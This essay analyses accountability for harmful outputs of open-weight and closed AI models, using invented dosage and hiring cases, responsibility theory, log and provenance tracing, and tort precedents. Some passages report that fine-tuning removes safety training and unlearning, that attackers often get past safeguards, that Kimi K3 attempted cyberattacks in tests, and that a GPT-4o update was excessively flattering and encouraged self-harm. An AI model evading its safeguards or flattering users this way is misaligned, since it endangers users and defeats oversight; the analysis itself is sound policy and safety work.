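# Accountability for Harmful Outputs of Open-Weight and Closed AI Models

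## The parties behind a model's output and what it means to hold them accountable

Artificial intelligence (AI) models answer medical questions, rank job applicants and write computer code, and some of what they produce is false, biased or dangerous. Accountability for such outputs means that someone has to explain them to someone else, and may face consequences if the explanation is poor. Several organisations usually contribute to a single output. One, the developer, trains the original model, another may alter it, another may supply the computers, and a business or public body uses it. Their relations depend heavily on how the developer makes the model available. Some developers keep the model on computers they control and sell access to it. Others publish it, so anyone can download, change and run it without dealing with the developer.

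### Weights and what a developer can release

A model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each layer, the software multiplies the incoming values by weights, adds the results, passes the total through a function and sends the output to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Nobody writes the resulting rules, so if a recruitment model ranks men above women, there is no line of code behind the ranking that a programmer could find and delete.

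Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. A company might take a general model's weights and continue training on medical dialogues or its own past hiring decisions. This changes the weights and the model's behaviour, though the original developer still did most of the work that went into the model.

With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or with hosts it has chosen, and everyone else sends requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. Some developers also publish the training data and code. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma list eight components of an AI system, each of which can be more or less open. They include computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a company adds before a user's message)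 and records of how the system runs. They think the usual division into open and closed is far too crude for making policy. The division does determine who can hold a copy of the model.

People often call open-weight models "open-source", and Nobel and colleagues find that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also equates the two. But source code and weights are different. Source code is the text that programmers write, and someone who has it can read how a program works and rebuild it. Weights are the product of training. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and alter it, but cannot look up its training data or repeat the training. For example, a patient who wants to know whether the training data included a faulty dosage table cannot find out just by downloading the model.

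### From developer to user

The developer chooses the training data, the tests the model must pass, which uses to advertise or forbid, and how to release the model. A modifier changes a released model, usually by fine-tuning, and may have very different aims from the developer. Nobel and colleagues recount that criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. A host stores a model for download or runs it on its own computers for others, so it decides which models to carry and what records to keep.

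The deployer is the business or public body that puts the model to use on or for other people. It picks the model for a task, writes the instructions, connects the model to documents or databases, and decides whether a person checks the outputs before anyone relies on them. The user types the request and acts on the answer. The output often harms someone other than the user, such as a job applicant who may never learn that a model ranked the applications.

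One organisation can fill several of these roles. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that providers change weights and safety layers after release, while deployers change the documents and instructions around the model. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says that the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the system and the user might share responsibility, and that open models make it harder to decide how to divide it.

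### Two cases, each in two versions

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the dosage case, a company offers a health app that runs on a language model. A user asks how much of a medicine to take, the app gives a dose that is far too high, and the user ends up in hospital. In the hiring case, an employer builds a recruitment tool on a model and uses it to sort applications. The tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The health company and the employer are the deployers.

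| | Closed version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | A developer, which keeps the weights | A developer, which publishes the weights |
| Who changes the weights | The developer alone | A modifier, which fine-tunes a downloaded copy |
| Who runs the model | The developer or a host it has chosen | The deployer |
| What ties the deployer to the developer | A contract for access | Perhaps only the licence that came with the weights |

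The injury is the same in both versions, and it may have originated almost anywhere in the chain. The wrong dose could come from errors in the developer's training data, from the medical dialogues the modifier used, from the app company's instructions, or from a question that left out the patient's age. The cause of the ranking is no easier to identify. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, observe that bias can enter with the choice of data and grow later, when a team selects among candidate models.

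### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) distinguishes them using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly in her eye makes her stumble and the poison kills her colleagues, she is causally responsible because she is part of the chain of events. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning she is a proper target for blame or punishment. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

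In both versions of the dosage case, the developer is causally responsible, since without its training run there would have been no model and no answer, but that settles very little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility on which most accounts agree: the person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it, must be able to know what might follow, and must be free to act otherwise. Ignorance is not always an excuse. As Lauwaert and Oimann note, a driver who runs a red light cannot plead that nobody explained the rule, because knowing it is part of a driver's role. An app company that never checked how often its model gets doses wrong is in much the same position.

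The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the account and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose that a health regulator summons the app company. The company has to hand over its test results and explain why it let the app discuss doses at all. The regulator questions the company, decides whether the testing was adequate, and can order changes or a fine. Under Bovens's definition, this is accountability even if no penalty follows, provided that the regulator, or someone acting on its findings, could have imposed one.

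Transparency falls short of accountability, because a company can publish information without having to answer to any particular forum. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this "publication without consequence". A developer that publishes its model's weights gives outsiders a great deal to examine but may still owe no one an explanation.

A company may also have to answer to several forums for the same output, each with its own standards. In the hiring case, a court would ask whether the employer broke discrimination law, while a recruiters' association might ask whether it followed good practice. It can also be unclear who deserves the explanation. Cooper and colleagues describe errors that put a whole group at higher risk but injure particular members of it. In the hiring case, the employer might owe an explanation to every woman who applied, or only to the one who would otherwise have got the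 job.

Legal liability, a duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, is one form of accountability. It does not always depend on blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that a party may have to answer for harm because it has the money to pay or is well placed to explain what happened. Some legal rules impose liability without proof of carelessness. Payment can also replace explanation. If the app company settles the patient's claim confidentially, it meets its liability, but the public does not learn why the dose was wrong.

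### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and she named "many hands" as one of the causes. When many people build a system, those closest to the harm are often not those who made the decisions behind it, so it is unclear whom to blame. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later described the levels at which this problem arises. No one person in a company makes every decision about a product, and different teams write different parts of it. Programs also depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware rather than the software.

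The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is a real precedent for the dosage case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and didn't notice that the machine was set to overdose. The investigators concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because any one of the failings might not have been fatal without the others.

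Ready-made models involve more parties, because a company that builds on one is using a component that many people already helped make. The developer designed the model for general purposes, but the deployer uses it for a specific one. If that mismatch causes harm, the developer may be partly to blame for not specifying what the model was fit for, and the deployer for not checking. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

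Bovens sees four options for a forum dealing with one large organisation. It can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to what that person did. Treating a company as a single actor removes much of the difficulty, because the patient in the dosage case need not find the engineer who chose the training data. It helps less when different companies contributed to the output. In the open-weight version of the case, the developer, the modifier and the app company have no common head, and the developer may not know that the others exist. A forum then needs evidence to work out what each contributed.

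### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, someone is to blame but it is hard to establish who. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. He reasoned that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, and that an operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

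A learning machine does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. Nobody gave a wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the lift's behaviour, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation, and nobody can read the information stored in a neural network as they would read a program. Matthias concludes that blaming either party would be unjust, but he thinks society will not give up such machines.

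His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. In the dosage and hiring cases, the weights stay fixed until some company changes them, so a company can test the exact model it is about to run. But tests cannot cover every question a patient might ask, so part of the difficulty remains.

The main reply is that people chose to build, release and use the system, and knew roughly what could go wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann draw an analogy to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment, but knew the risk and decided to drive, which they consider enough for responsibility. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be held responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers.

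The dispute depends on whether the company could foresee the harm, and research on language models supports the reply that it could. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a model whose probabilities match its training data must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate. That rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the data. A company that offers medical answers from a language model can therefore foresee that some will be wrong, even though no one can predict which question will get the wrong dose.

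Lauwaert and Oimann consider the user the most obvious person to blame, citing a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. In the dosage case, the app company resembles the commander because it picked the system and could weigh the risks, whereas the patient had little means of doing so. They add that even a real responsibility gap need not be a moral disaster, since engineers can often repair a faulty system even when there is no one to punish. A repair might protect the next patient, but it would not give the hospitalised patient an explanation, and someone must still have a duty to make it.

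*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) notes that some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Lauwaert and Oimann do not go that far, accepting that there may be no one to blame where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This exception matters most for the developer of an open-weight model. In the closed version of the dosage case, the developer can still change the model after the app company starts using it, whereas in the open version it decides to publish before any modifier has changed the weights. How far the open-weight developer is to blame for the wrong dose then depends on how much of the modifier's work and the app company's use it could have anticipated at release.

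## What a developer can still control after releasing a model

A developer can limit a model's harmful outputs in six main ways. It can choose the model's training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, suspend customers who misuse the model, replace the model with a corrected version, or stop offering it. The developer of a closed model keeps all six controls while it runs the service. Publishing the weights passes some of these controls to other companies and ends others.

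### The levers

Training data and safety training affect the model's weights, so every copy carries their effects. In a common form of safety training, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. A developer could use this method to teach a model to ask for a patient's age and weight before discussing doses. In both versions of the dosage case, the developer does this training before the app company gets the model. The developer can also repeat it later in the closed version, but in the open version the modifier trains the model next and may undo what the developer taught it.

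Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. One might block any dose above the maximum in a reference table. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off. This matters because a model's built-in safeguards can fail. In government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers compared K3 with closed US models whose outer safeguards they had turned off, but the public versions of those models run with them on.

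A developer has to know who is using its model and how before it can suspend a customer. With a closed model, it can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks its terms. It also has usage logs, which help in tracing an output. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs no account, so the developer can't suspend them. A host that runs an open model for paying customers can suspend them, but they can run the same weights elsewhere.

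A developer can also correct a closed model for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI had no way to take back. But the fault in GPT-4o came from an update. The developer of a closed model may introduce a fault overnight for everyone who relies on it, whereas a deployer running downloaded weights changes its model only when it chooses to.

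The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, which makes the old one harder to find, but it cannot make anyone switch. In the open version of the dosage case, the modifier would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected weights, and the app company would then have to install the result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking abilities of open models.

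| Lever | What happens to it when the developer publishes the weights | Who holds it in the closed dosage case | Who holds it in the open dosage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Its effects last, though others can add training | Developer | Developer before release, then modifier |
| Safety training | Its effects go out with the weights, but others can undo them | Developer | Developer before release, then modifier |
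| Filters on inputs and outputs | They become optional for whoever runs the model | Developer and app company | App company |
| Account suspension | It ends for downloaded copies | Developer over the app company, app company over its users | App company over its users |
| Updates | The developer can offer them but not impose them | Developer | Modifier and app company |
| Withdrawal | Existing copies keep working | Developer | App company, for its own copy |

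In either version, the app company can simply stop its app from giving doses.

### How easily safeguards come off

Safety training mainly changes how a model tends to answer and leaves much of what it has learned in place, so more training can reverse the change. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make doing so laborious.

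A modifier can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, warns that small, apparently harmless changes can have this effect and that standard tests often miss the damage. In the open version of the dosage case, the modifier might fine-tune on ordinary medical dialogues and end up with a model that no longer asks for the patient's age. Repeating the developer's safety tests would be sensible, but it might not catch the problem.

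Many developers of closed models also give up some control by selling fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy on them without handing over the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of both the open model Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo with very few examples and at trivial cost. If the app company in the closed dosage case bought such a service, it would share control over the weights without holding them.

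When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the developer can inspect the customer's examples, refuse the job, test the result and shut down the private copy. Gomes understates these powers in arguing that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. However, these powers protect people only if the developer uses them, and its other defences are far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time.

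### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material before training has given more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this method on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), using all the text for some models and filtered text for others. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, and a small classifier could then separate the dangerous ones from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents were not flagged, so the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

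The team tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. That was more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after the main training. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly defeated a rival method, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models. A developer that filters its training data therefore has some protection against people who modify the model carelessly, as well as those who do so with hostile intent.

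The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt, and an app with a search tool could supply such passages. No defence they tried withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. They also concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, because the dataset for their attacks and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were small, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective when another team tried it on gpt-oss.

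Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity requires no precise facts, while scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. If they are right, filtering will do little in the hiring case, where the fault is a tendency to rank women lower. It does not suit the dosage case either, because a health app needs to know about medicines, and its developer must remove wrong information rather than dangerous information.

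In October 2026 Moonshot tried the approach on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth, and the released model was still much better at hacking than K3.

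These figures describe the model as Moonshot released it and don't measure how much of the difference a hostile modifier could undo. There is reason to expect the model to be less resistant to such changes than those in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training was already in the weights. Hacking is also hard to separate from defending and writing software, which Moonshot wants its model to do well.

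Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Until it published them, it had as much control over the model as a closed developer has. Casper and colleagues favour such staged releases because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before the weights are public.

### Does responsibility follow control?

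Many people find it natural that whoever controls a choice should answer for its results, and *Responsibility follows control* (Dries Buytaert, 2026) defends this principle for AI. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal and supports open weights, argues that a model developer should answer for training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. A repository that distributes the weights should answer for what it displays about their origin and for its security checks on files. A product builder should answer for what data and tools the system can reach, which actions need human approval and what the system records. Users should answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later causes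 harm.

The principle fits Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control. It also gives those who can still prevent harm a reason to act. Suppose several users of the health app had already complained about wrong doses. In the closed version, the developer could have corrected the model, so it should explain why it did not. In the open version, the developer could have published a warning and a better model, but only the app company could have stopped the app from giving another wrong dose. EU product liability law contains the related test of manufacturer's control.

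A developer decides whether to give up control of its model. If it publishes the weights, it knows that it cannot recall them and that some people will strip out the safeguards. It resembles a driver with epilepsy who chose to drive. Nobel and colleagues describe how a developer could release its model "as is" and then argue in court that it could not have prevented later uses because it had no control over them. They warn that the most irreversible kind of release "may carry the least legal risk". If courts accepted this argument, developers could reduce their liability by giving up control, and closed developers would have a similar incentive to monitor their customers less.

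Buytaert accepts part of this objection, agreeing that developers must answer for the choice to release a model and that release could be the last moment of meaningful control over a catastrophically dangerous one. But Buytaert would let a government block publication only on clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A wrong dose falls far below that threshold. The threshold applies only to whether a government should forbid a release, so a developer can be free to publish a model and still have to answer for publishing it carelessly.

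The developer's responsibility is again limited to what it could foresee. The developer of a capable general model can expect someone to adapt it for medicine. It can test how the model handles doses, publish the results and warn against uses where the model fails. It can hardly foresee that a particular app company will instruct the model to always give a dose, even without knowing the patient's age. Under this objection, the developer is therefore answerable for the risks it knowingly released, but not for everything that others later do with the weights.

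### Judging openness component by component

Discussing control of "the model" as a whole can also obscure who controls the part that caused the harm. Nobel and colleagues argue that opening one component of an AI system may serve one purpose while defeating another. Their eight components include operational controls, such as filters, and the application layer, which covers the user interface, connected databases, tools and permissions. Two systems with identical weights can behave very differently because their application layers differ. System prompts, which can change a model's behavior without changing its weights, can matter just as much. Within days of receiving new instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims, xAI's chatbot Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

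In the open version of the dosage case, anyone can download the original weights, but the app company may keep its instructions, drug database and logs secret. Anthropic does roughly the reverse with Claude, keeping the weights closed but publishing the system prompts. Nobel and colleagues think the law should treat these choices differently, because publishing prompts and documentation helps outsiders oversee a system, while publishing weights removes control over it. They argue that liability can currently discourage the more useful kind of openness, since injured people can use safety tests and logs as evidence in a lawsuit.

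Their approach demands a lot of regulators, who would have to examine a whole system rather than check whether its weights are public. They acknowledge that components affect one another in ways that nobody can reliably predict. The weights also affect what the developer can still do more than the other components do, because anyone with a copy can discard the developer's prompts and filters. Looking at components is more useful for comparing the other parties, since it can distinguish a wrong dose that came from the modifier's medical dialogues from one that came from the app company's database.

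The developer could have tested the model on questions about doses before release, the modifier could have tested its fine-tuned copy, and the app company could have blocked the answer. Each could have prevented the patient's injury, so control alone does not determine which of them must explain it or pay for it. That also depends on what each company knew, what it promised and what legal duties it had.

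## Tracing a harmful output to a model and a party

The patient has to show where the wrong dose came from before anyone can decide which company should explain or pay for it. This requires identifying the model that produced the answer, its version, whose instructions shaped the answer, and who was running the model. Uncertainty about these facts compounds. If the evidence makes each of the four 80% likely, and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

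| Fact to prove | Where proof can fail in the closed dosage case | Where proof can fail in the open dosage case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The app company may use several developers' services and not record which one answered | The app company may hide, or not know, which original model its copy derives from |
| Version | The developer may have updated or retired the model since | The app company may have overwritten the file |
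| Instructions | The developer and the app company may both have added some | The app company wrote them, but the modifier's fine-tuning can have a similar effect |
| Operator | The developer may have passed the request to a host | The app company may have rented computers from a host that keeps no records |

The effect of the instructions is often the hardest to isolate. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that it can become impossible to tell whether an output came from the user's request, the system's own choices or both. Sometimes an experiment can help. An investigator could ask the model the patient's question 100 times with the app company's instruction to always give a dose, and 100 times without it. If the wrong dose appeared 30 times with the instruction and twice without it, the instruction clearly contributed. This test requires the same version of the model and the full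 text of the conversation.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, would trace a harmful output further back, to the people who supplied the training data, ranked the model's answers and wrote its guiding principles. A flaw in the data, rankings or principles reaches every deployment of the model unless something downstream catches it. So if unrelated health apps built on the same model all give the same wrong dose, the fault probably lies with the developer. Even then, it may be hard to tell which of the developer's decisions was at fault, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

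### Logs and who holds them

A log is an automatic record of requests and answers, which can include the time, the account, the model version and the system prompt. With a complete log, an investigator could trace most of the chain from an output to a model and a party. In the closed dosage case, the developer and the app company may each have a log, but in the open case only the app company or its host can have one.

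These are also the companies that the patient might sue. News organisations suing OpenAI over copyright, including The New York Times, have asked a judge to penalise it for its handling of evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content. Whether or not the accusation is true, outsiders can hardly check that a company's logs are complete or that it searched them properly. The EU's new product liability rules let courts order disclosure, but this doesn't help if the company never kept the logs.

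Logs are also central to lawsuits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the province and victims' families allege that OpenAI was negligent. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 a US judge refused to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations sealed and ordered their release on December 8 with narrow redactions. OpenAI had banned one account linked to the killer in June 2025, but a second stayed active, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026). Because a log only links a conversation to an account, someone still has to establish who used the account.

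Lee, a lawyer, concludes more broadly from the ruling that what people type into a chatbot is a company's record, which lawyers can demand and read out in court. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside reviewers read millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A health app that logs everything holds medical details about all its users for the sake of the few it may injure. Deleting logs after a few months would reduce the intrusion. A few months might be long enough for the hospitalised patient, but a rejected job applicant in the hiring case might not suspect anything for years.

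### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from the favoured half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words in a text. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million. In a ten-word answer, the same proportion would be seven favoured words, but ordinary text contains seven or more about 17% of the time.

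Watermarks work better in essays than in medication doses, because there may be only one correct way to write the name of a medicine, which leaves the software little room to favour one word over another. Rewording the answer also weakens the watermark. Whoever runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking software, as they can with filters. Even a clear watermark shows only which system produced the words, not what instructions it was given.

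A fingerprint is a mark in the model's weights. A developer might train its model to answer a secret nonsense phrase with a particular sentence. An investigator could then type the phrase into the health app and check for that sentence. The developer has to plan this before release. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) notes that such changes to training can make the model worse, and that most methods of this kind offer no guaranteed level of confidence. Watermarks placed in a model during training often have trouble surviving ordinary fine-tuning, which is what the modifier does in the open dosage case.

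### Testing whether one model derives from another

Nikolić and colleagues developed a test that needs no mark. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so a modified model tends to resemble its parent more than it resembles unrelated models. The tester sends a model and its suspected parent the same short, random prompts and compares the first token of each reply. The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two models agree.

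A score means little by itself because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The tester therefore compares the suspect model with control models that are not its ancestors. Suppose the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 36%. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise less than once in a thousand tries. The tester finds that the suspect derives from the alleged parent only if it agrees with that model more often than with every control, by a statistically significant margin. The tester also adjusts for the number of comparisons to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

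The team tried the method on more than 600 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the models it identified as derived really were (precision), and it found 80–90% of all the derived models (recall). On the set of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

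Civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so these rates look good enough for one link in the chain. But they apply to collections in which most models were derived from another. If the test were run on a large number of mostly unrelated models, a higher share of the matches would be false. Precision also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, it fell to 55% on the general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set.

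The test is hard to apply to the open dosage case for several reasons. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independent medical models may look related because they share a subject. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, and they did not design the test to catch a modifier who deliberately disguises one. The test also needs answers to hundreds of meaningless prompts (choosing the most informative ones cut the number from 3,000 to 500), and a health app might refuse to answer them. The largest models they tested had 4 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

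A successful test would identify the original model but not the source of the error. To find the source, an investigator could put the patient's question to both the original model and the modified copy. If only the modified copy gives the wrong dose, that suggests the modifier introduced the error. With open weights, anyone who has both files can run this comparison. If the model is closed, the patient depends on the developer to preserve the old model and let someone query it.

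Model-sharing sites offer a simpler source of evidence, since an uploader can state which model a new one derives from. But an uploader who has broken the original licence has a reason to lie. Nikolić and colleagues describe a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, so one false or missing entry can prevent investigators from tracing the earlier versions. A checksum, a short code that software computes from a file, is harder to dispute because changing a single weight changes the code. If the app company recorded its model's checksum, an investigator could confirm that a surviving file is the model that produced the dose.

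### Does untraceability reward open release?

A victim who sues normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that this requirement can push developers towards the riskier kind of release. If an attacker uses a downloaded copy of a model, the victims will often struggle to prove which model was used. If the attacker uses the developer's own service, there may be a log. A developer concerned only with lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish a model's weights, even if criminals could misuse them.

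Here the victim cannot prove which developer to sue, even though a court might be willing to hold that developer responsible. Nobel and colleagues raise a different concern, that developers could escape liability by giving up control. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive exists whether or not the law requires proof of carelessness. Under negligence, though, a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose if someone traces the harm. Strict liability does not discourage that choice in the same way, because it ignores whether the choice was reasonable.

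The argument is a deduction about incentives, illustrated with an imagined cyberattack. It works best for anonymous misuse and less well for the dosage case, where the patient knows which app gave the dose and the app company has a strong reason to name the model's developer if that means sharing the damages. Tracing is more likely to fail if the app company has gone out of business or never kept records. A closed developer can also use logs to show that its model gave the correct dose or never received the question, whereas the developer of an open model has no comparable way to prove its innocence. That advantage matters little while the victim bears the whole burden of proof, but it becomes valuable if the law shifts some of that burden to the developer.

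### Presumptions when evidence is missing

One remedy would be to presume that a closed developer's model caused the harm unless the developer can show otherwise. In some cases, courts already relax the rules for proving that carelessness caused harm, and *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) offers a precedent for missing records. A father and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law accepted as a substitute, and nobody saw what happened. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel had created the gap in the evidence. The court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

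Deleting records can have the same effect. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* discusses a 1999 California case against a lawyer who let someone destroy a client's defective car before the client could use it as evidence. The court would not let the lawyer benefit from the lack of proof. The article applies this reasoning to a shop that erased its video of a customer's fall, and a developer that erased the log of a wrong dose would be in a similar position.

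The analogy is limited because the motel had broken a specific legal duty, and the family had evidence strongly suggesting that a competent lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. A patient would similarly need to show that the developer had a duty to keep logs and that its model probably answered the question. Without the second requirement, every closed developer could be presumed guilty after every anonymous cyberattack. Companies might also respond by keeping all conversations indefinitely, which would cause the harm to privacy already described.

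A presumption that applied only to closed developers would also strengthen the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, because a developer could avoid the presumption by publishing its weights. It would be fairer to apply the presumption to whoever was running the model and should have kept the records, which in the open dosage case is the app company. This rule would help the patient, but not the victim of an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home and keeps no logs.

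### Dividing the bill by market share

When nobody can identify the maker of a harmful product, a court can divide the cost among the possible makers. The precedent is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), also from the Supreme Court of California. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out which company's drug her mother had taken.

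The court allowed her case to go ahead if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the relevant market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took. On damages of $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000. It might pay for injuries it did not cause in one case and too little in another, but over many cases its payments should roughly match the harm done by its own pills. Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company could have to pay even though it probably did not cause the plaintiff's injury.

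That rough match depends on the pills being equally dangerous, whereas AI models differ in how dangerous they are. One developer may have tested its model carefully on medical questions while another did no testing. If both paid by market share, the careful developer would pay for the careless one's mistakes and gain little from its extra work. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, since a single original may have thousands of modified copies with different safeguards.

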